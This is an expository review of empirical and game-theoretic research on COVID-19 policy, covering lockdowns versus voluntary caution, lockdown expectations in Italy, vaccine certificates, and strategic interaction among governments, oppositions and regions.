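Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used phone location data to count customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses from March to mid-May 2020. By the week of 12 April, visits had fallen by 60%, and much of the fall came before most legal orders. A growing outbreak both frightens customers and prompts governments to act. A simple comparison of weeks with and without a shelter-in-place order therefore mixes the effect of the orders with that of fear, and its estimate that the orders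 cut visits by about half is too high.

Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared businesses in the same commuting zone but under different rules. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa were not. In this comparison, the estimated effect of an order shrank to about 7%. Visits fell further where more people had died, and the busiest shops lost over 70% of their customers at the low point, while the quietest lost about 45%. When states and counties lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%.

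Comparing the two sides of a boundary misses anything that affects both, including some effects of the orders themselves. If the Illinois order frightened people in Iowa, or made them expect an order of their own, they stayed at home too, and the order looks weaker than it was. The effect also seems to grow over time. When Goolsbee and Syverson estimate it separately by week, the coefficients add up to a fall of about 12% from an order's second week, which is still small next to 60%.

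Restrictions on particular businesses had larger effects. Orders aimed at restaurants and bars cut visits there by about a quarter and sent customers to food shops. *Covid-19 restriction policies and shopping streets* finds that footfall dropped by 45 to 50% around the start of each of two lockdowns. Closing shops can empty shopping streets while having a much smaller effect on overall activity. The evidence on jobs is more divided. Goolsbee and Syverson cite one study that attributes 60% of the fall in American employment to state policy, though it could not rule out that the fall began earlier. *Japan’s voluntary lockdown* cites another that found no significant difference in new unemployment claims between states that had and had not closed schools.

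Andersen, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending*, compare Denmark and Sweden, which had similar outbreaks until early March 2020. Only Denmark closed much of its economy. Using the accounts of about 860,000 Danske Bank customers, Andersen and colleagues estimate that spending up to 5 April was 29% below its normal path in Denmark and 25% below in Sweden. They attribute the difference of just under 4 percentage points to the Danish shutdown.

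A national shutdown lowers prevalence, so it can crowd out people's own caution. The comparison of Denmark with Sweden includes this effect, which the American one mostly removes. The University of Copenhagen's *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity* (2020) reports that young Danes cut their spending by about 10% more than young Swedes, while elderly Danes cut theirs by about 5% less than elderly Swedes. Andersen and colleagues attribute the smaller cut among elderly Danes to the lower risk of infection in Denmark. If they are right, the bank data show that the shutdown crowded out caution among the elderly, who were most at risk from the virus.

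But Sweden also had restrictions. It banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 11 March, lowered the limit to 50 on 27 March and restricted restaurants to table service. *Social Distancing Policies in the Coronavirus Battle* contrasts Danish laws with Swedish recommendations. The 4 points therefore measure what stricter, binding rules added to advice and a few bans. This matters especially for the age results, because from 16 March the Swedish government advised people over 70 to limit close contact with others. Some elderly Swedes may have spent less because they followed that advice, not because the virus was more common.

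A small effect on spending does not imply a small effect on health. Deaths in Sweden and Denmark diverged two weeks after the Danish shutdown, with weekly mortality rising to over 40% above normal in Sweden and levelling off at about 5% above normal in Denmark. Syverson told Chicago Booth that, because of the externality, there can still be a case for restrictions beyond the caution people choose themselves. However, in *Voluntary or mandatory restrictions?*, Andersson finds from European data for 2020 that the economic cost rises rapidly with additional restrictions, while their further effect on deaths is small.

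### Fear of the virus or foresight about the government

Governments could still have been leaders even though people retreated early, because acting earlier in the calendar doesn't make someone the first mover. At least three explanations fit the same data. People may have reacted to reported deaths without thinking about the government. They may have guessed how strict the government would be and chosen how cautious to be, as in a simultaneous game. Or they may have foreseen how the government would respond to rising cases and adapted to that rule before the government issued an order, as followers can.

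Expecting a lockdown could make people more careful or less. Someone who expects one next week might cancel a trip that she would have to abandon anyway, and protect herself until prevalence falls. She might also visit her friends while she still can. A fall in visits before an order is therefore evidence of neither simultaneous play nor leadership by the government.

Levels of caution are hardly more informative. In the small game, people take caution of $1/3$ under simultaneous play and $4/11$ when the government leads. This difference is only 9%, and nobody knows how much people fear infection or dislike staying at home accurately enough to detect it. A better test would compare two places with the same outbreak and the same restrictions, where only one government had committed in advance to a published rule. Neither the American nor the Scandinavian study makes this comparison.

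*In science we (should) trust* reports a survey of 11,558 people in nine countries, in which roughly three quarters said they had already complied with social distancing before their country's lockdown. People tend to overstate their compliance in such surveys, however, and the answers don't show whether respondents distanced because of the virus or because they expected a lockdown.

### An end date that kept moving

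Italy's government began a national lockdown on 9 March 2020 that was due to end on 3 April, then extended it to 13 April and later to 3 May. Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures*, ran surveys of about 900 people each in mid-March, early April and late April. They asked respondents when the lockdown was officially due to end and how long they expected it to last. They then described extensions of a few weeks, a few months and an indefinite period, in random order, and asked whether respondents would isolate more, less or as before under each.

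| Survey | Knew the official end date | Expected the lockdown to end then |
|---|---|---|
| 18–20 March | 73.5% | 2.8% |
| 8–10 April | 64.7% | Few |
| 22–24 April | 93.4% | Nearly 40% |

In March, the date was public, but almost nobody believed it. At first this did little harm to compliance. Phone data from about 170,000 users show that physical proximity between people remained very low after the first extension, which nearly everybody had expected. Proximity rose after the second extension, although cases were falling by then and the weather was improving.

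In every scenario, between 63% and 70% of respondents said they would carry on as before. The share who would isolate less rose from 12.4% for an extension of a few weeks to 19.5% for an indefinite one. Compared with an extension that matched their expectations, a longer one made people 1.5 times as likely to plan less isolation, relative to carrying on as before, and a much longer one made them 2.0 times as likely. Extensions shorter than expected had little effect. The strongest reaction, a ratio of about 2.7, came from people who had believed the official date.

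A government that has just regained some credibility therefore has more to lose from another extension. But Briscese and colleagues measured intentions and didn't change expectations experimentally, so it may be that people who expect a lockdown to end soon take the disease less seriously. The estimates hardly change after controlling for fear of infection, which only the first survey recorded, or for how carefully people were already isolating. When they also include people's expectations and the length of the extension as separate variables, the effect of a bad surprise becomes smaller but remains.

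The survey doesn't show why bad surprises matter. Briscese and colleagues think that people judge an extension against the end date they expected. People might also lose faith in the government's competence, or find that they can't afford another month without work. Publishing the criteria for an extension, as Briscese and colleagues suggest, would help with the first two problems but wouldn't replace lost income.

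### Announcing a reward for vaccination

COVID certificates came closer to a Stackelberg policy than most lockdowns did. In summer 2021, France, Italy and Germany announced that people would need proof of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test to enter restaurants and many other places. People could respond before the rule applied, and each person's choice determined whether she could go in.

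Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake*, estimated how many more people got a first dose as a result. For the course of vaccination without certificates, they used a model of how new products spread. If $x$ is the share of the population with at least one dose, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \left(1-\frac{x}{K}\right)(p + qx).$$

Here $p$ is the rate at which people decide on their own to get vaccinated, $q$ measures how strongly they imitate others, and $K$ is the share who would ever get vaccinated. The curve rises slowly at first, steepens as imitation spreads and flattens as it approaches $K$. Oliu-Barton and colleagues fitted it to the 100 days before each announcement and extended it to the end of the year.

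| Country and date of announcement | First dose by then | First dose by end of 2021 | Modelled without certificates | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 12 July | 53.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% | 13.0 (9.7 to 14.9) |
| Italy, 22 July | 61.6% | 80.1% | 70.4% | 9.7 (5.4 to 12.3) |
| Germany, 10 August | 62.5% | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 (2.6 to 6.9) |

The estimated effect depends heavily on $K$, the level at which vaccination would have levelled off without the announcement. The fitted value for France is 65.8%, and the modelled curve has almost reached it by December. If the true level were 70%, the estimated effect would be about 4 percentage points smaller. Fitting the curve to only 60 days makes the results very unstable. The model also assumes that nothing else changed people's minds after the announcement, although the more contagious Delta variant was spreading at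 the time.

Oliu-Barton and colleagues checked this with a second method, synthetic control. For each country, they built a weighted average of up to 14 countries without certificates that had previously followed a similar path. The results agreed with those of the curve until late September, after which too few countries without certificates were left for comparison. Delta probably doesn't explain most of the early increase, since it reached the comparison countries too. Other researchers, using different methods and shorter periods, put the effect at 8 to 13 points in France, 7 to 12 in Italy and 3 to 5 in Germany. The effect in France looks solid, but its exact size and the ranking of the countries are less certain.

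France and Italy each announced a single national rule, which President Macron presented on television in France, according to the background article *COVID certificates*. In Germany, the requirement applied only where weekly cases exceeded 35 per 100,000 people, and states differed in their rules and enforcement. The German effect became statistically significant only at the end of November, when certificates became compulsory at work. We would expect this pattern if leaders have less influence when their policies are harder to observe. However, Germany also acted later, and three countries are too few to separate the two explanations.

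The estimates also don't isolate the effect of the announcement. They run to the end of the year and include every later extension of the rules, so they combine people who got vaccinated because they expected a restriction with people who did so after a restaurant had turned them away. Only the first group responded to the promise of a restriction. Uptake between the announcement and the first day of enforcement would be a better measure of that response, although some of those people might have planned to get vaccinated anyway and just done it sooner.

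### The last evening before a lockdown

Advance notice can also lead people to do what the government wants to prevent. On 8 March 2020, Italy locked down Lombardy and 14 provinces in neighbouring regions. A draft of the decree had leaked the evening before, and newspapers reported that people were hurrying to catch trains from Milan to the south. On 9 March the government extended the lockdown to the whole country.

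Such departures do the most harm when the disease is still rare at the destination. Suppose 10,000 people leave a region where 0.5% are infected, so about 50 of them carry the disease. If their destination already has 500 infected people and cases double every three days, the arrivals bring its epidemic forward by less than half a day. If the destination has only 10 infected people, they bring it forward by almost eight days. The newspaper reports aren't enough to determine how large the effect was in Italy, because they don't include how many of the travellers were infected or how many would have gone south that weekend anyway.

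Goolsbee and Syverson looked for a similar rush in the United States and didn't find one. In the week before an order, visits to businesses were 0.8% lower than in places without an impending order, and the margin of error excludes an increase of more than about 1%. A weekly figure could still miss a rush confined to one evening, and the comparison would miss a rush that happened equally on both sides of a boundary. Customers also didn't travel further to shop once an order was in force. But these data cover trips to businesses, so they provide little evidence about people who leave a region altogether.

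The two cases also gave people different reasons to hurry. An American under a shelter-in-place order could still buy groceries the next day, but someone in Milan who wanted to join her family elsewhere had to leave before the closure took effect. A government can prevent a rush by imposing a closure as soon as it announces it, or by covering the whole country from the start so that people have nowhere better to go. Both approaches give businesses no warning, including restaurants that have just stocked up on perishable food.

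## Several governments, and leaders who follow

People who leave a region before it closes carry infections to places where its government has no authority. The models so far have one government in charge of everyone. Aurell and colleagues leave competing regulators out of their model, but they note that US states and EU member states worked against each other in 2020.

### Two leaders with a common border

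Suppose two identical countries play the small game, and a share $m$ of everyone's contacts is with people from the other country. Someone in country 1 with exposure $x_i$ then faces a risk of

$$x_i\,\big[(1-m)X_1 + mX_2\big].$$

Each government considers only its own residents' welfare. It is the Stackelberg leader over its own population, because people see the restrictions before they decide how cautious to be. But the governments choose their restrictions at the same time, so they play a Nash game with one another.

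A joint government would still set $g = 3/11$ in both countries, whatever $m$ is. Two separate leaders restrict less:

$$g = \frac{6-7m}{22-23m}.$$

If half of all contacts cross the border, this is $5/21$, or about 0.24. A sixth of a restriction's benefit then goes to people abroad, and the government imposing it ignores that share. Restrictions also crowd out caution abroad. Each unit of restriction lowers exposure at home by three quarters of a unit but raises it abroad by a quarter of a unit, because people there feel safer and take less care.

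The table compares two leaders with two governments that take everyone's caution as given.

| Contacts across the border | Restriction, caution taken as given | Cost | Restriction, both lead | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.2778 | 0.273 | 0.2727 |
| 10% | 0.322 | 0.2761 | 0.269 | 0.2727 |
| 50% | 0.273 | 0.2727 | 0.238 | 0.2744 |

Governments that take caution as given make two errors. Overlooking crowding out makes them too strict, and overlooking infections abroad makes them too lenient. In the last row, these errors cancel exactly. When governments lead, they correct only the first error, which leaves them worse off than if they had taken caution as given when more than about 36% of contacts cross the border. That share is far higher than between most countries, but possible between a city and its suburbs. Two leaders can therefore lose by moving first, although a single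 leader who knows how people will respond can't.

Lindamulage De Silva, Lasaulce and Morărescu (2021), in *On the efficiency of decentralized epidemic management and application to Covid-19*, measure such losses by the price of anarchy, usually the total cost in the Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost achievable under joint control. They use it to determine when decisions can acceptably be left to regions or countries. For the two leaders in the last row, the price of anarchy is only 1.006. In *A game theory analysis of decentralized epidemic management with opinion dynamics* (2024), regions can also try to influence public opinion, and the game has exactly one equilibrium.

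### Reopening too early

*Decentralized governance may lead to higher infection levels and sub-optimal releases* (Lampert, 2022) studies when two governments should end a strict quarantine. Under strict quarantine, prevalence falls by 5% a day after a 14-day delay. Under loose quarantine, it grows, by 7% a day in the first case. When it reaches 0.1% of the population, the government has to impose strict quarantine again to protect hospitals. People travel between the countries only while both quarantines are loose. Each government wants to spend as much of the time as possible under loose quarantine.

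Each round loses 14 days to the delay, however long the quarantine lasts, which makes long quarantines worthwhile. In a country without travellers that starts at the 0.1% limit, with the rates above, 60 days of strict quarantine bring prevalence down to the model's minimum of 0.005%. This allows 43 days of loose quarantine, so the country spends 37% of the time under the loose regime. If the government ends strict quarantine after 30 days, it gets only 21 days of loose quarantine, or 33% of the time, and average prevalence is 0.062% instead of 0.040%.

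To solve the game with travel, Lampert tries 200 release dates for each country and simulates all 40,000 pairs. The joint optimum is the pair with the highest total payoff, weighted by population. To find the Nash equilibrium, he works out each government's best date for every date the other might choose, then looks for the pair in which each date is the best response to the other. Each government fixes its date in advance and can't react to infections in the other country.

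He considers two similar countries, two countries where one has a worse outbreak, and a badly hit US state and the rest of the country. In all three cases, both governments release earlier in the Nash equilibrium than in the joint optimum. Prevalence then reaches the limit sooner, average infections are higher, and the countries spend more time under strict quarantine, which each government was trying to avoid.

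This happens for two reasons. Each government ignores the infections that its travellers cause abroad. And if prevalence is high in a neighbouring country, a government gains less from bringing its own prevalence very low, because travellers soon raise it again. So one government's early release makes early release more attractive to others. Below a certain amount of travel, the equilibrium and the joint optimum are the same. Above it, the loss relative to the joint optimum grows with travel. This is a reason to limit travel even when quarantines are loose, although the model leaves out the drawbacks of doing so.

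People in this model don't respond to policy, so neither government leads anyone. The early release comes entirely from the game between the governments.

### Trade between two leaders

In Acharya, Jiang and colleagues (2024), *International Policy Coordination in a Multisectoral Model of Trade and Health Policy*, each government leads its own households. Before the outbreak unfolds, it commits to a schedule of consumption taxes, which discourage contacts, and import tariffs. Households then decide how much to work and what to buy. Buying services spreads the disease, at home and across the border, but buying manufactured goods doesn't. Each of the two countries sets a total of four taxes and tariffs for each of 260 weeks, so an equilibrium consists of 2,080 numbers. Acharya and colleagues found only one equilibrium in an extensive search, but they can't prove that there are no others.

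The disease starts in country A and peaks later in country B. When the governments don't cooperate, A restricts consumption at home during its wave but makes imported services cheap, because they infect its residents less than domestic services do. A ignores the infections this causes in B. Acharya and colleagues call this an "infect-thy-neighbor policy". B responds with higher tariffs on services.

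Under coordination, A instead raises its tariffs and B lowers its own, so that demand for A's products holds up while A keeps its people at home. B also produces more, which lets people in A work less at the most infectious time. B accepts some additional infections in return for the same help when its own wave comes. Both countries end up healthier and richer than without coordination. Restrictions that nearly shut down the economy lead to worse health and lower welfare than even the uncoordinated policies.

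Coordination depends on a promise between governments. By the time B needs help, A has already received its share, and its health ministry would prefer to keep B's infections out. Acharya and colleagues argue that commitment matters little in the uncoordinated case, since A then charges B high tariffs anyway. That argument doesn't apply to the coordinated plan, where A is supposed to keep its tariffs low. For A to keep its promise, either a treaty would need some way to enforce it, or the two countries would have to expect many more waves.

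### National guidelines and local decisions

Governments are also stacked on top of one another. Jia, Mate and colleagues (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Hierarchical Epidemic Control*, model a national government, states and counties. The national government announces a recommended level of activity between 0 (complete lockdown) and 1 (normal life). The states see it and announce their own levels, and the counties then decide what actually happens. A county that chooses activity $x$ when its state recommends $x_s$ bears the cost

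$$\kappa \cdot \text{infections} + \eta\,(1-x) + \gamma\,(x-x_s)^2,$$

where the weights $\kappa$, $\eta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1. The last term is a penalty for non-compliance, such as a fine, a lawsuit or damage to the county's reputation. States face the same kind of penalty for departing from the national guideline.

If each unit of activity adds $b$ to the county's infections, its best response is

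$$x = x_s + \frac{\eta - \kappa b}{2\gamma}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.2$, $\eta = \gamma = 0.4$ and $b = 0.5$, the county exceeds the state's guideline by 0.375. A state that wants activity of 0.6 should therefore recommend 0.225. But the state is penalized if 0.225 is far from the national guideline. The national government faces no such penalty, so it can exaggerate its guideline freely.

The game has to be solved from the bottom up, because a state can judge a guideline only if it knows what the counties will do. In Jia and colleagues' first algorithm, best response dynamics, the counties take turns choosing their best activity until none can gain much by changing. The algorithm repeats this calculation for every guideline a state considers, and repeats the states' calculation for every guideline the national government considers, which takes too long when there are many counties.

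The second algorithm replaces the infection formula with a quadratic approximation. This makes the conditions for a county's best response simple enough to add as constraints to the state's problem, so a single optimisation gives the state's guideline and all the counties' responses. The algorithm then recalculates the approximation around this answer and solves the problem again. Jia and colleagues reported in 2022 that it is faster and finds better solutions, but the abstract of the journal version, Jia, Mate and colleagues (2025), no longer includes that claim. In the largest experiment, with the 62 counties of New York and the 21 of New Jersey, the second algorithm sometimes found no solution, and the researchers had to use the first.

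Decentralisation usually raises the total cost, as the national government measures it, or leaves it unchanged. The exception in the experiments with made-up data is when the national government puts 80% to 95% of its weight on infections, the only range in which a separate policy for each county can do better than one national policy. Local governments in these experiments always put nine times as much weight on infections as on the cost of restrictions, equivalent to a national weight of 90%, so their goals are close to the national government's in that range. Decentralisation might work less well if counties cared mainly about business.

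Jia and colleagues also look for free-riding, which they measure by how much more activity one state allows than the other. It appears when the penalty for non-compliance is close to zero and the outbreaks differ greatly, with 10% of people infected at the start in one state and 70% to 90% in the other. The badly hit state has few people left to protect and stays open, while its neighbour has to be strict. Even a modest penalty removes most of the difference. In the experiment with real population and traffic data, New York free-rides on New Jersey, but Jia and colleagues chose the infection rates themselves and set New York's higher. A gap in policy is also an imperfect sign of free-riding, since a state where nearly everyone is infected might stay open even if it had no neighbour.

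The paper measures fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all counties bear the same cost and approaches 1 when one county bears everything. In the experiments with made-up data, the coefficient never exceeds 0.1, even if counties do as they like, and it drops further once counties care a little about their state's guideline. This happens even when the two states disagree about priorities.

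### Orders that the majority wants

A population can also influence its government. In McAdams and Day (2024), *The Political Economy of Epidemic Management*, a political leader orders people to stay at home or to go out whenever a majority prefers that to being left alone. People care only about the present. They gain from going out, and gain more if others are out too, but they risk infection. Those who haven't been sick can't tell whether they are susceptible, infected without symptoms, or immune after an infection without symptoms. The leader can give separate orders to this group, to the sick, and to people who were sick and have recovered.

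The course of policy depends on whether people can spread the disease before they have symptoms. If they can't, the leader never forces healthy people to stay at home, because they can't infect one another and each one who goes out makes going out more worthwhile for the rest. Fear of the sick may still keep them all at home. The majority then wants an order to go out, because everyone would gain if they all went.

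If the disease spreads only before symptoms appear, any healthy-looking person may be infectious. Early and late in the epidemic, few are infectious, and everybody goes out voluntarily. In between, each person may want to go out but prefer that everyone stayed at home, so the majority may support a stay-at-home order. In this case the leader never orders people to go out.

Since people look only at the present, majorities can be short-lived. In one of McAdams and Day's examples with symptomatic spread, healthy people would rather stay at home. The leader alternates between letting them do so and forcing them to go out, and infections repeatedly rise and fall. Unlike the governments that caused concern on Marginal Revolution, this leader is content to keep switching. A leader who waited for strong demand before switching would switch less often.

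Support for isolating the sick can also collapse too soon. In another example, meeting a sick person brings a social benefit of 3, and catching the disease does a harm of 4. At first nearly everyone is susceptible, so the majority wants the sick isolated. Suppose half the population has since been infected, and half of those never had symptoms. Someone who has never had symptoms is then still susceptible with probability $2/3$, so her expected harm from the meeting is about 2.7. This is less than the benefit, so the majority drops the isolation. Each case then leads to 2.5 others, instead of the $5/6$ it would have led to with isolation, and a large second wave follows.

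McAdams and Day find their results consistent with two real epidemics. COVID-19 spread largely before symptoms appeared, and most government measures limited activity. SARS in 2003 spread mainly from people who were already ill, and officials in Toronto isolated the sick and tried without success to coax anxious residents back into public life. But Toronto didn't order people to go out. SARS also infected fewer than 10,000 people worldwide, so officials had little reason to restrict the healthy, whatever the majority thought.

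Such a government leads at any given moment, but over the course of the epidemic it follows the majority. It compares the equilibria that its possible orders would bring about and picks one, as a Stackelberg leader does. Its orders also achieve something that people can't achieve separately, because they bind everybody at once. But it has no aims of its own and can't commit to future policy, and it drops an order as soon as the majority changes its mind. McAdams and Day note that if a government could commit, citizens who looked ahead would ask it to commit to the path that is best for society.

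### Government, opposition and lobby

A government may also hesitate because of its political rivals. *Early, rapid, aggressive* (Carrozzo Magli, Bauch and colleagues, 2025) models a government that chooses between strong measures, which make infections fall, and mild ones, which only slow their growth. The opposition publicly calls for one or the other. A business lobby always wants mild measures. Voters aren't players, but the politicians worry about losing their support.

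Carrozzo Magli and colleagues call a government responsible if it takes strong measures whatever the opposition says, and irresponsible if it always takes mild ones. A "partly responsible" government would like to act strongly but puts avoiding criticism first. A partly responsible opposition also prefers strong measures, but it would rather criticise the government than agree with it. If we score outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), the game between these two looks like this, with the government's payoff first:

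| Government's measures | Opposition calls for strong measures | Opposition calls for mild measures |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4, 2 | 2, 4 |
| Mild | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

If the government acts strongly, the opposition does best to call for mild measures. The government would then rather switch to mild measures, whereupon the opposition would call for strong ones, and so on. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. The opposition calls for strong measures with probability $p$ that makes the government indifferent:

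$$4p + 2(1-p) = p + 3(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \tfrac14.$$

By the same reasoning, the government acts strongly with probability $1/2$. Strong measures with the opposition's support happen only one time in eight. Carrozzo Magli and colleagues interpret this as a stalled decision, since no government would decide on a lockdown at random.

The stall would end if the government had to commit publicly to one policy before the opposition spoke. The government would get a payoff of 2 from strong measures and 1 from mild ones, so it would choose strong measures for certain. This would help the public, but the government has a political reason to avoid committing itself, because its average payoff in the random equilibrium is 2.5.

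The other cases have clear outcomes. A partly responsible government acts strongly at once if the opposition is responsible, because it can count on support. If the opposition is irresponsible and always attacks strong measures, the government chooses mild ones. For fully responsible and irresponsible governments, the result follows from the definitions.

Mild measures don't last under a partly responsible government, because the harm from severe illness grows exponentially while the economic cost of restrictions grows steadily. At first, though, mild measures look increasingly better, since strong ones cost more from the first day and severe cases appear only after a delay. A government that looks at the early figures may conclude that it was right to be cautious about lockdowns. A more effective mild policy can also prolong the mistake. With infections that last five days, cases double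 about every four days if each leads to 1.9 others, and about every ten weeks if each leads to 1.05. In the second case, severe cases build up for so long before the government sees the danger and switches to strong measures that there can be more of them by then than under a moderately less effective policy.

The model grew out of the disaster in the Italian province of Bergamo, where deaths in March 2020 were about 600% above normal after local and national authorities delayed closing the area. Carrozzo Magli and colleagues cite news reports of pressure from business, but they say it is hard to obtain the evidence needed to establish whether such a game caused the delay.
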